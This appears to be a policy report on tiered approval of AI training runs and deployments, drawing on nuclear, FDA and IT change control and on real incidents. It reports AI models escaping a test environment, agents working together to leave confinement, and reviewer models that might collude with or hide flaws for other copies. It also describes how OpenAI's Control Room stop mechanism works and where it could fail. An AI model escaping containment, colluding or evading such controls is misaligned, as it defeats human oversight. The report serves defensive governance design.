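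The NRC requires the operator to write down the reasons for its answers in enough detail for an independent reviewer to follow them without asking the author, so a checklist of yes and no answers isn't enough. The operator also has to send the NRC a summary of these evaluations at least every 24 months. An AI request form could ask for a sentence of explanation beside each answer, which takes a few minutes and makes it harder to tick "no" seven times without thinking.

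"Minimal" needs a numerical definition, but the one in the guidance lets small increases add up. For the radiation dose from an accident, an increase is generally minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current figure and the legal limit. If the limit is 25 and the current figure is 5, the operator can go up to 7 without approval. The next change starts from 7, so it can go up to 8.8. After seven such changes, the figure can reach 15.4, using up more than half of the original margin. The guidance adds a separate cap for many types of accident, which eventually limits the total increase. An AI developer can avoid most of the problem by measuring every change from the last version that someone individually approved.

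### The steam generators at San Onofre

In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant under 10 CFR 50.59, without prior approval for the design changes. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Edison shut the reactor down, and neither of the plant's two working reactors ran again.

NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* concluded in 2015 that the company had been entitled to proceed without a licence amendment. The company's violation was failing to check the design properly for vibration. Nobody had recognised the fault, so nobody considered it when applying the eight criteria. But World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that a former senior official in the NRC's regional office told the agency's inspector general that the company should have asked for an amendment.

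Most of the nuclear criteria require the operator to predict harm, and people can't report a danger they haven't noticed. This is a bigger problem for AI, because a new model's abilities are hard to predict. A developer's list should therefore include some factual questions, such as how much compute a run uses and how many people the model will reach. If the nuclear criteria had included a factual question such as "does this replace a major component?", the San Onofre generators would have gone to the regulator, though the regulator might not have found the fault.

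The NRC is now moving towards numerical estimates of risk. In a guide announced in June (Federal Register, 2026), it accepts an alternative to the eight criteria for newer kinds of plant whose licences rely more on such estimates. In July it proposed letting any operator use such estimates in 50.59 reviews, for instance by calculating how often a change would damage the reactor core. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that doing so would be optional and would supplement the existing analysis. The NRC's slides, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), give December 2026 as the estimated date for the final rule.

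AI developers can't yet apply the NRC's criteria about frequency. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody knows how often a model of a given kind escapes from its test environment. The criteria about new types of accident and changed methods carry over to AI better.

### Approving future changes to a medical device

The manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI, such as a program that examines skin lesions, may want to retrain it every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

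FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the August 2025 version keeps them. The manufacturer describes each planned change, the method for making and testing it, and the benefits and risks. The method has to cover how staff will manage the data, retrain the model, measure its performance and deliver the update. It includes the pass marks, so the manufacturer can't choose them after seeing the results.

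The FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. Retraining on new data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner may qualify. The device has to keep its intended use. If the manufacturer doesn't or can't follow the plan, it will probably need a new submission. Selling the altered device without one can lead to seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

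The rules also address drift to some extent. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with an earlier one that had a plan must use the version of the earlier device from before any changes under that plan.

The main lesson for an AI developer is that advance approval can cover more than trivial work. IT organizations approve standard changes in advance because experience suggests they are low-risk. Under an FDA plan, the agency may allow even a significant change because the manufacturer has to pass a test that the agency has already examined. A developer could likewise approve a type of fine-tuning in advance if it comes with fixed tests and pass marks.

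Advance approval works only if the tests measure what matters. A test set of labelled images can show whether a skin-lesion program still does its one job, but a general chatbot has no single job to test. A plan with preset pass marks would probably have let through the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, since OpenAI had no test for flattery. Advance approval therefore suits narrow models, small audiences and closed experiments much better than it suits a public chatbot.

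### Seven questions with cut-offs

The next table shows an illustrative scheme invented for this report, with cut-offs that no developer or regulator uses. It assumes a company whose newest model is also its largest, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the high compute tier starts at half of that, 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Question | Rules out standard status | Makes the change major |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute will the model have gained since its last individual approval? | More than 0.5% of its pre-training compute, or 10^21 FLOP if that is higher | More than 5%, if the lineage total is at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
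| Could the model move up a capability tier? | Yes, to medium | Yes, to high |
| Will users, permissions or irreversibility increase? | Any increase | Any of the three goes up a tier, for a model of medium or high capability |
| How many people will meet changed behaviour before the company has checked it on a smaller group? | More than 10,000 | More than 10 million |
| Does the change remove or weaken a safeguard? | Yes, on any model | Yes, on a model of high capability |
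| Could the model fail in a way that no current safety case covers? | Unsure | Yes |
| Does the change alter a test or limit that decides the class? | Any alteration | The alteration puts something in a lower class |

A change is major if any answer falls in the right-hand column, regardless of the other answers. For a pre-training run, all of the compute counts as gained.

The company checks the classes in a fixed order. A change is an emergency if it has to happen now to end or prevent an incident, and it may not widen the model's audience, add permissions or increase its capability. Any other change is major if at least one answer makes it major. If none does, the change is standard when it exactly matches an approved type and nothing in the middle column applies. Everything else is normal. InvGate's order for IT starts with the standard class, but checking for major changes before standard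 ones is safer here because a model may have moved up a tier since someone approved the type.

### Seven requests

The newest model has medium capability, and only its research team uses it. The public uses an older model that took 10^25 FLOP to train and has low capability. In the table's averages, low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

| Request | Compute | Capability | Audience | Average | Highest | Class from the questions |
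|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment of 10^21 FLOP on a small model | Low | Low | Low | 1.0 | Low | Standard |
| Pre-training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | High | Medium | Low | 2.0 | High | Major |
| RL extension of the newest model with tools, 8 × 10^24 FLOP | High | High | Medium | 2.7 | High | Major |
| Access to the newest model for 3,000 staff | High | Medium | Medium | 2.3 | High | Major |
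| System-prompt edit for 500 million people | Medium | Low | High | 2.0 | High | Major |
| Fine-tune of the newest model that removes refusals, for 12 testers | High | Medium | Low | 2.0 | High | Normal |
| Urgent rollback of the public model | Medium | Low | High | 2.0 | High | Emergency |

Averaging the tiers gives exactly 2.0 for four very different requests, including a huge training run and the rollback of a faulty update. The highest-tier rule puts six of the seven requests in the same class. The questions separate them better, although four are still major because most of these requests are unusually serious. The questions reduce the approval work for ordinary requests. For example, a small fine-tune that corrects the newest model's date formats would be high under the highest-tier rule but normal under the questions.

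The experiment is standard because it belongs to an approved batch and starts from one of the small models listed for that batch. The same job on the newest model would not match any approved type, so someone would have to assess it.

**The pre-training run** is major only because of its compute. The company forecasts medium capability, which it has handled before, and the run has no tools.

**The RL extension** is major because it adds 20% to the model's compute and because the top of the forecast range for its hacking ability is in the high tier. Its audience is in the medium tier because thousands of copies of the model will work without a person involved.

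**Staff access** moves the model from a closed environment to the company's internal tools, which raises the permissions entry from low to medium. It involves no training, so a scheme that covered only training runs would miss it.

The prompt edit is a major change because the team wants to release it to all users on the same day. If the team released it to 1% of users first and checked the results, only 5 million people would encounter the new behaviour before the check. The edit would then be a normal change, so the safer release would also get a quicker decision.

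**The fine-tune that removes refusals** is the hardest to place. Testers need it to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and waiting for senior executives to approve each one would delay the discovery of dangers. But a stolen copy would be very useful to a criminal. The normal class seems right if the twelve testers work in a closed environment, the approval sets a date for deleting the weights, and the safety case for that environment doesn't rely on the model refusing harmful requests. Another company could reasonably classify it as major.

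**The rollback** restores a version that was already approved for the same audience. Nuclear inspectors distinguish maintenance from a change in a similar way, by checking whether the plant will return to the same configuration (NRC). The engineer should still check why the company replaced the old version, because a rollback could bring back a security hole.

### What happens when a cut-off moves

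Since the cut-offs are partly arbitrary, a designer should find out which ones matter. The next table shows the effect of changing each cut-off while holding the others fixed.

| Cut-off | From | To | Requests that change class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high compute tier | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training run: major to normal |
| Added compute that makes a run major | 5% | One-third | None |
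| Most users in the low audience tier | 50 | 5,000 | None |
| Capability at which removing a safeguard is major | High | Medium | Fine-tune without refusals: normal to major |
| People reached before the first check | 10 million | 1 billion | Prompt edit: major to normal |

Raising the start of the high compute tier puts two requests below it but changes the class of only one. The RL extension, with a lineage total of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, stays major because the model could reach high capability. Only the compute tier made the pre-training run major, so that run loses its senior review if the compute estimate or the cut-off is wrong.

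The company's own growth could cause the same shift. Once it completes a run of 10^26 FLOP, the high tier starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The people who approve major changes should know this before it happens.

The one-third figure, which comes from the EU's rule for modified models, makes no difference here because the capability question already determines the class. But if the forecast underestimated the model's capability, only the 5% limit would make the RL extension major, so the overlap is worth keeping. Staff access likewise keeps its class when the number of users rises from 50 to 5,000, because the model's permissions still go up a tier.

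Seven requests are too few to settle the cut-offs. Before adopting a scheme, a company should classify last year's requests with it and count how many would have been major. If there are three a month, the senior approvers can read each one properly. If there are sixty, the company should find out which question made so many of them major and either move its cut-off or approve some of that work in advance.

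### Earning and losing standard status

Suppose the company fine-tunes its public model every week for a business customer, using the latest transcripts from that customer's help desk. The assistant has 5,000 users and low capability, and each run takes 10^21 FLOP. The runs start as normal changes. After 20 in a row with no incident and no reviewer having to alter the plan, the team could apply for standard status.

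Twenty clean runs are less reassuring than they sound. They show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of such runs go wrong. Sixty would bring that down to about 5%, but would take more than a year. The record is therefore a minimum requirement, and the company should rely mainly on limits that keep any one failure small. For this type, they might be:

- **Starting point:** the previous week's version of this assistant and no other model.
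- **Data:** transcripts from this customer only. Nobody can fingerprint next week's transcripts in advance, so the system records the fingerprint each week and a person reads a random sample of 100.
- **Compute:** 10^21 FLOP per run, and 5 × 10^22 in total since the last individual approval. The total is 0.5% of the model's pre-training compute and allows 50 weekly runs.
- **Use:** the same customer, no more than 10,000 users, and no new tools or permissions.
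- **Tests:** fixed pass marks for accuracy, refusals and flattery, measured against the last individually approved version.
- **Expiry:** twelve months after approval.

If the tests allow a one-point drop in refusal score, comparing each version with the last individually approved version limits the total drop to one point. Comparing each version with the one before it would let the assistant lose 50 points in 50 weeks without failing once.

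If a run fails a pass mark, the team doesn't release the result, and that type of run loses its standard status until someone has found the cause. An incident has the same effect, and so does any change to the procedure, which is the rule Mathenge and Hall give for IT. The status also ends when the compute total reaches its limit, the approval expires or the underlying model moves up a capability tier. Software can withdraw the status automatically in most of these cases. Once the status has ended, the next run of that type is a normal change.

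A team shouldn't have to start over after a minor fault. Five clean runs under the corrected procedure might be enough to restore the status, or the full 20 if the fault reached users. If the team knowingly departed from the plan, the company should treat its next application as a new type and ask why the limits didn't stop the run.

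## Choosing approvers and limiting the wait

The next table lists approvers and time limits for the classes in the illustrative scheme. A company could reasonably halve or double the limits.

| Class | Who approves | If they are away | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The software that launches jobs | The job waits | Seconds |
| Normal | A peer from another team and a safety reviewer, who must both agree | A named deputy for each | Two working days |
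| Major | The heads of research, safety and security, each with a veto | A named deputy for each | Five working days |
| Major, for the few largest decisions | The same panel, then a committee of the company's board | The committee's other members | Two weeks |
| Emergency stop | Any one person on duty | Anyone else on duty | None: they act at once |

For a standard change, the software compares the run's starting checkpoint, compute, data and network settings with the approved type. Anyone who can edit those checks can in effect approve any run, so an infrastructure team that trains no models should control them.

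A normal change gets two reviewers, a peer and a safety reviewer, because they look for different faults. The peer has run similar training and can spot a broken grader. The safety reviewer asks what the model can reach, who could copy the weights and which result would stop the run. The launch software should refuse the job until both have signed. OpenAI already lists multi-party approval among its controls on access to unreleased weights, so the technique is familiar. If a company has 40 normal changes a week and each reviewer spends two hours on each change, the reviews take 160 hours a week, full-time work for four people. If the company doesn't set that time aside, reviewers will sign without checking carefully.

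The panel for major changes resembles the group of senior people who can veto frontier RL at OpenAI. The head of security belongs on the panel because containment failed in both of OpenAI's 2026 incidents.

Directors can't judge a training plan in detail, but they can decide whether the company should take a risk at all. Four decisions seem large enough for them: starting a run that could put a model in the high capability tier, publishing the weights of a model of medium or high capability, resuming work after a model has harmed outsiders, and overruling a veto. Of the seven requests classified earlier, only the RL extension would go to the directors.

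The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that OpenAI's employees decided how quickly to resume training and evaluation after models had worked together to escape their confinement. State attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about this type of decision, and the group holds that the nonprofit must ultimately answer for it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the directors knew at the time. Requiring board approval for such restarts would at least put the directors' agreement on record.

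Some requests will not clearly fit one class. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. The safety reviewer could similarly decide ordinary cases, but the person who wants the run should never choose its class.

### Expertise, independence and written reasons

Few people understand training, security and virology equally well, so a panel must be able to consult outside experts. OpenAI's advisory group can get independent expert opinions on the evidence it receives, and the company accepts that these experts may not be experts in AI. A biologist who has never trained a model can still judge whether a model's answers would help someone grow a dangerous virus.

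An approver whose bonus depends on a launch date has a financial reason not to delay the launch. Reviewers should not report to the project's leader, their pay should not depend on the project's schedule, and nobody should announce a launch date before the approval. A conflict of interest is easier to miss when a reviewer joined from the project team last month. The protocols for outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Internal reviewers could follow similar rules, such as waiting six months before they review their old team's work. In a small company this might exclude everyone who understands the run, and the company would then have to bring in an outsider.

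Deputies matter more when several people must agree. If each of three panel members is unavailable on 10% of days, all three are available on only 73% of days. If each has a deputy who is also away 10% of the time, the company can fill all three seats on 97% of days. These figures assume that absences are independent, which is false in late December, when many people are away at once. If an approver misses the deadline, the request should go to the deputy and never count as approved by default.

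Approvers should write down their reasons, in a paragraph or two for a normal change. OpenAI documents the reasoning behind its advisory group's decisions, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. That gives people outside the review a chance to notice something the reviewers missed.

Approvers should also list the conditions that would make their reasons out of date, as OpenAI does, and turn as many of them as possible into automatic checks. If an approver relied on a training environment having no internet access, the launch system could try every hour to reach an outside address from that environment and stop the run if the attempt succeeded. Forrester considers the records that automated release tools keep far more rigorous than manual ones, so the launch system is also a good place to store the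 approval.

The panel also needs options besides yes and no. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. For a training run, a panel might approve the first fifth of the compute and ask for a better test before approving the rest.

### One veto or a majority

Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each objects to 40% of bad proposals and 5% of good ones. If one objection stops a proposal, a bad one gets through only when all three reviewers miss the problem, which happens 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time. The panel therefore stops 78% of bad proposals, but also 14% of good ones (1 − 0.95³ = 0.143).

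Under majority voting, at least two reviewers have to object to block a proposal. The chance of this is 35% for a bad proposal (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³) and 0.7% for a good one. The majority catches fewer bad proposals than a single reviewer would, because each reviewer misses most problems and the others can outvote whoever finds one.

These figures depend on the reviewers being independent, and three people who read the same document are not. If the document leaves out the flaw, all three will miss it. Suppose this happens with half of the bad proposals, and each reviewer objects to 80% of the rest. Each still catches 40% overall, as before, but the panel's results change:

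| Rule | Bad proposals stopped | Good proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 40% | 5% |
| Any one veto, independent reviewers | 78% | 14% |
| Majority, independent reviewers | 35% | 0.7% |
| Any one veto, same incomplete document | 50% | 14% |
| Majority, same incomplete document | 45% | 0.7% |

When reviewers work independently, letting any one of them veto a proposal catches more than twice as many bad proposals as a majority vote. If they all rely on the same incomplete document, vetoes catch only slightly more than a majority vote, but false alarms are as common as with independent reviewers, assuming reviewers still raise those independently. A panel that only reads the team's safety case might therefore just as well decide by majority vote.

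The better remedy is to give the reviewers different evidence. One could read the training plan, another could look at the raw results from smaller runs, and a third could try to get out of the training environment. Careful readers could all have accepted the false assumption about internet access in OpenAI's September safety case, but an engineer sending test requests from inside the environment might have found the gap. Reviewers should also record their first opinions before they talk to each other, because people tend to adopt the most senior person's view.

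Most vetoes will be mistaken even if the reviewers are good. If five proposals in 100 are bad, independent reviewers with vetoes will stop about four of them, along with 14 of the 95 good ones. Reviewers who veto a proposal should therefore name a specific problem that the team can fix or disprove, and review the proposal again within a day or so.

All these rates are invented. A company could estimate its own by slipping a few deliberately flawed proposals into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

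### What the wait costs

Suppose a run needs 50,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used to train AI models, at $2 an hour each. That is $100,000 an hour, or $2.4 million a day. If a board meets weekly and papers are due three days ahead, the average wait is 6.5 days. Leaving the accelerators idle for that long would cost $15.6 million.

A company should rarely lose that much, because other work can use the chips during the review. If that work is worth 90% as much as the planned run, the loss falls to about $1.6 million. Teams usually know their allocation weeks ahead, so a five-day review can start during planning and finish before the chips are free, which brings the loss close to zero.

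The remaining problem is delay to the research, and the price of chips is a poor measure of how much that delay matters. A run that finishes a week late may delay a product, or every experiment that depends on its result. Work that nobody could plan suffers most, as in IT. A review process that starts a month ahead doesn't help a team that sees something odd in Tuesday's results and wants a follow-up run on Wednesday. Most such runs should be small enough to fit an approved batch, and the two-day limit for normal changes is mainly for the others.

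False alarms add to the cost. If each one leaves the chips idle for a week, the 14% false-alarm rate under vetoes adds an average of $2.4 million to the cost of each good proposal for a run of this size. If the reviewers look again within a day, the average is about $340,000. A company that wants vetoes therefore needs a panel that can reconvene quickly.

DORA suggests measuring how long changes wait for approval, and what percentage of low-, medium- and high-risk changes need a person to approve them. An AI developer could also measure how many accelerator-hours sit idle during a review. If that number is near zero, complaints about the burden of review are probably about something else, such as paperwork.

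### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth having when:

chance of harm × share of the harm that the review prevents × loss > cost of the review

A review takes up reviewers' time and delays the run. The RL extension needs 10,000 accelerators for about 23 days. Suppose it has a 2% chance of causing an incident like OpenAI's in September 2026, and that such an incident would leave 50,000 accelerators idle for 11 days, at a cost of $26.4 million. If the review prevents half of these incidents, it is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $26.4 million = $264,000.

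If six people spend three days each on the review at $2,000 a day, their time costs $36,000. That leaves $228,000 to cover the wait. Ten thousand idle accelerators cost $480,000 a day, so the review pays for itself only if they sit idle for less than about 11 hours.

So far the calculation includes only the company's own losses. Suppose there is also a one-in-10,000 chance that the run leads to a disaster costing other people $100 billion, and that the review would prevent one such disaster in ten. This adds $1 million to the value of the review and raises the acceptable wait on idle chips to about two and a half days.

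A company that ignores harm to outsiders will therefore choose a much shorter review than one that counts it. Nobody can measure the one-in-10,000 figure, and colleagues could argue about it for months. Keeping the accelerators busy during the review is more productive, because it reduces the cost to $36,000 and the review is then justified on either estimate.

### AI agents that request runs

AI agents can now propose an experiment, write the code and launch the job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI has also had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem, and in August it expected models to do most of its security work soon. The public evidence is patchy and doesn't show what share of training runs agents start, but someone designing an approval scheme now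 should expect that share to grow.

The number of requests would overwhelm human reviewers. If 1,000 agents each propose three small runs a day and a person spends ten minutes on each proposal, the reviews take 500 hours a day. That is full-time work for more than 60 reviewers, who would soon stop reading carefully. So routine runs by agents have to be standard changes, which software approves.

The limits on those changes have to apply to all the agents together. The batch approval described earlier allowed 200 jobs of 10^21 FLOP each, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP in total. If each of the 1,000 agents had its own such approval, together they could use 2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than five times the compute of the example pre-training run. If they shared one approval, they would use it up in less than two hours. The company needs a larger shared limit, and a named person should be accountable for how the agents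 use it.

An AI agent's request should get the same change class as a person's, but another copy of the agent's model can't serve as the independent peer approver. The two copies would probably share blind spots, and if the model has a hidden loyalty, both copies have it.

A record of clean runs is also specific to the model that produced it. While using the long-running model internally, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured, and it paused access. If a company switches its agents to a new model, the types of run that the old model carried out safely should become normal changes again until the new model has its own record.

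For comparison, NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new and complex issues. Critics worried that product teams would in practice be judging their own risks.

An AI developer whose agents launch thousands of small jobs would automatically approve an even larger share than 90%, so that figure is not alarming in itself. The source of the answers on the form matters more. A questionnaire about a social media feature depends largely on what the team chooses to write. For a training job, software can read the starting checkpoint, compute limit, data fingerprints and network permissions directly, which leaves the requester less room to play down the risk. But software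 can't determine the purpose of the run or whether the grader rewards the right behaviour, so automatic approval should be limited to types of run that a person has already examined.

### Whether an AI may review

IT departments already use software to help judge changes, and Forrester notes that ServiceNow and other vendors apply machine learning to assess their risk. A modern AI model could do far more than score risk. It could read all the training code and a large sample of the data in minutes, and it would check the three-hundredth request as thoroughly as the first.

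The reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the proposal, or deliberately help it. As an example of its second tier of loss-of-control risk, OpenAI describes a model that can insert subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review. If a developer's best model can do that, its approval of another copy's work provides almost no assurance. A model from a different developer would be more independent, but the first developer would have to show it confidential code.

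A sensible compromise is to let an AI reviewer object to changes but not approve them. If it objected, a standard change would go to a person and a normal change would go to the panel. Otherwise, the usual human approval would still apply. A dishonest AI reviewer could waste time with needless objections or fail to object to a bad change, but it couldn't let through anything that the other checks would have stopped.

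Whether an AI reviewer is practical depends on its rate of false alarms. With 3,000 agent jobs a day, a reviewer that flags 1% of them gives people 30 to examine, and one that flags 5% gives them 150. The company should test the AI reviewer with planted flaws, as it would test human reviewers. If the AI reviewer catches 90 out of 100, its true catch rate for flaws of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. The result is weaker evidence about flaws that a clever model would design to escape the reviewer.

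### One person to stop, full approval to restart

Any one person on duty should be able to stop a run without asking the project's leader, because a mistaken stop is cheap. Stopping 10,000 accelerators for four hours costs $80,000, plus any work since the last checkpoint. If a real escape would cost the $26.4 million from the earlier example, stopping makes sense whenever the alarm has more than a 0.3% chance of being real. The company should also promise not to penalise anyone for an unnecessary stop. Otherwise, a junior engineer at 3 am will wait for someone senior.

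The September incident suggests how much this would help. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the alert came about 12 minutes after the model's first successful query to the outside chatbot. If the person who acknowledged the alert three minutes later had stopped the run at once, the model would have had outside access for about 15 minutes instead of about two hours and 40 minutes.

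Some stops don't need a person. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is a good automatic trigger because a run in a closed environment has no legitimate reason to reach the internet. Less clear signs, such as a model seeming to suspect a test, are better left to a person, because stopping automatically for them would halt the run every few hours.

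Restarting a stopped run needs a new approval, because the stop is evidence that the original approval may have been based on a mistake. The people who approved the run should check the cause and test the repair before they approve the restart. If the run was a normal change and one of its safeguards failed, the restart should go to the senior panel instead.

OpenAI followed roughly this order with its long-running model. It used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. A restart plan should set priorities like this, because otherwise the team that complains most will probably go first.

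Approvers can give full approval without waiting for the next meeting. If every restart took 6.5 days, stopping the same run would cost about $3.1 million, and the stop would make financial sense only if the alarm had at least a 12% chance of being real. Staff would learn to ignore weak alarms. The approvers or their deputies therefore need to be on call, so that they can confirm a false alarm and restart the run within hours.

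Other emergency changes, such as closing a security hole or restoring an older version of a public model, need one approver from the on-call list. Someone who took no part in the change should review it within two working days.

### OpenAI's Control Room

An engineer with the authority to stop a run also needs a reliable way to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system connects every research job that generates model output, including a model's attempts during RL, model tests and data processing.

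凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI stops a training job. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, raises an alert or pauses the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because that software briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

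A large group of agents can do a lot in 35 seconds. If 10,000 copies of a model each write 100 tokens a second, they write 35 million tokens before the stop takes full effect. Even so, the September run would have ended much sooner with a 35-second stop and someone willing to use it.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests for model output until Control Room is working again. An attacker, or a model, therefore can't keep a job running by disabling the control. But a fault in Control Room also stops research. If it were down for 0.1% of the year, or nearly nine hours, 50,000 accelerators would lose about $880,000 worth of time. Engineers may be tempted to add a bypass after the first long outage, so any change to the system should count as major.

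Control Room stops a model from producing more output, but it can't recall what the model has already sent. A program that the model started on another machine may keep running because it no longer needs the model, and so may a stolen copy of the weights. A pre-training job that generates no text would presumably never request permission, so the company needs another way to stop it.

The system does not cover models that customers use. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI can withdraw those models separately. Experts quoted in the press doubt that a simple switch would work for a widely deployed model, because it runs in many data centres built to keep running if any one fails, and the developer may not control them all. Stan gives this as a reason for caution about new laws.

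A US bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system, whereas one by Senator John Kennedy would leave control of shutdowns with the companies. According to Stan, an order that California's governor signed in September requires state officials to work towards a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models and to test it regularly. Developers should test their own controls whatever the law requires. Every month, a company could trigger a stop on a real but unimportant run, without warning the team on duty, and time how long it takes. This could reveal a broken automatic stop, like OpenAI's in September.

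## How changes avoid review and how to detect it

Even with good rules and careful approvers, a change can miss review. Software may put a change in too low a class, colleagues may disagree about whether it needs review, a business partner may release it early, or an engineer may ignore the procedure. All of this has happened at large companies, including AI developers.

### A fatal change rated "Low"

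On 8 July 2022 the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its mobile, internet and home phone networks across the country for about 26 hours. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call emergency services. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the outage to a change that Rogers had rated low-risk.

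Rogers was upgrading the core of its network in seven phases. It rated the first change High risk and later ones Medium, but its rating algorithm counted earlier successes in a change's favour, and by the sixth phase the rating had fallen to Low. Xona Partners explains that Low-risk changes didn't need extra scrutiny, approval from higher up or a laboratory test. While tidying the configuration of some routers, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing data those routers passed on. The data flooded the core routers, which crashed within minutes.

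Five successes were poor evidence about a sixth change that involved different work. Even for identical changes, five successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 45%. The success of the earlier phases also gave no information about how bad a failure would be, and deleting that filter could take down the whole network.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with reinforcement learning in stages. Suppose a model spends five stages on programming puzzles in a closed environment and gets a web browser in the sixth. A rule that lowers the class after each clean stage would give the sixth stage the least scrutiny, even though it is the first with internet access. A clean record should lower only the estimated chance of failure, and only for the same type of work. It is also safer for every stage to keep the class of the whole plan unless the plan's approvers agreed to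 a lower one in advance.

Organizations usually guard against a wrong class by having someone other than the requester set it. This stops people from playing down the risk of their own work, but it wouldn't have helped Rogers, where an algorithm already set the rating. A better rule lets software raise a class by itself but requires someone outside the project to approve any reduction. At Rogers, an engineer who knew the routers might well have asked why deleting a routing filter counted as low-risk.

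Rogers has since replaced the algorithm, and the new one would have given a High rating to the change that caused the outage. This is weak evidence that the new algorithm works, because anyone who designs a rule after an outage will make sure that it covers that outage. Xona Partners calls the new algorithm complex, expects its quality to become clear only through use, and recommends continuous audits of the procedures for rating risk. A company could also test its rules before relying on them. Experts would classify fifty invented requests without seeing the software's ratings, and the company would then examine every request that the software had put in a lower class than the experts had.

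Rogers' new method lowers a change's risk rating if the company tests the change in a laboratory. This is reasonable as long as the rating falls only after the change has passed the test. In an AI scheme, a promise to test a model later should not lower the class of the run.

Rogers had also made several changes on the same night. Engineers first tried to reverse the wrong one and took about 14 hours to find the real cause. An AI developer that changes a cluster's network settings, monitoring and training code in one evening would have the same trouble working out which change let a model escape.

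### A disputed exemption at OpenAI

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review models before release. Microsoft says the two companies agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review. With such a trigger, people can still dispute whether a new version of a model the board has already seen needs another review.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described such an argument under oath in May 2026. She said Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her that the company's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go before the board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". According to AI Directory, Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and found Kwon's account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the board reviewed the model. Windows Central, citing the Wall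 Street Journal, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

Altman rejects the general accusation. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that a lawyer listed Murati among four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, and told the court he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Neither statement addresses what he told Murati about the lawyers.

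Murati was testifying in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who owns a competitor of OpenAI, and she now runs her own AI company. But she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust*. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) describes the case as a battle over OpenAI's shift away from its original form, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the safety board is right.

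Whoever is right, Murati heard about the exemption second-hand and had to ask Kwon whether it existed. A company can automate that check by having its release software accept an exemption only if the person granting it has entered it in the approval system under their own name, with a reason. Lawyers are also the wrong people to grant exemptions, because they can judge whether a law or contract requires a review, but not whether a model is safe enough to skip one.

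OpenAI's directors depended on second-hand information too. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told them the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. A misunderstanding could have produced the same error, but directors who can look up the approvals themselves can catch a wrong answer without having to decide whether it was a mistake or a lie.

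### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board cleared it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises a New Yorker investigation, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, and confirmed it only after the New Yorker published its article in April 2026.

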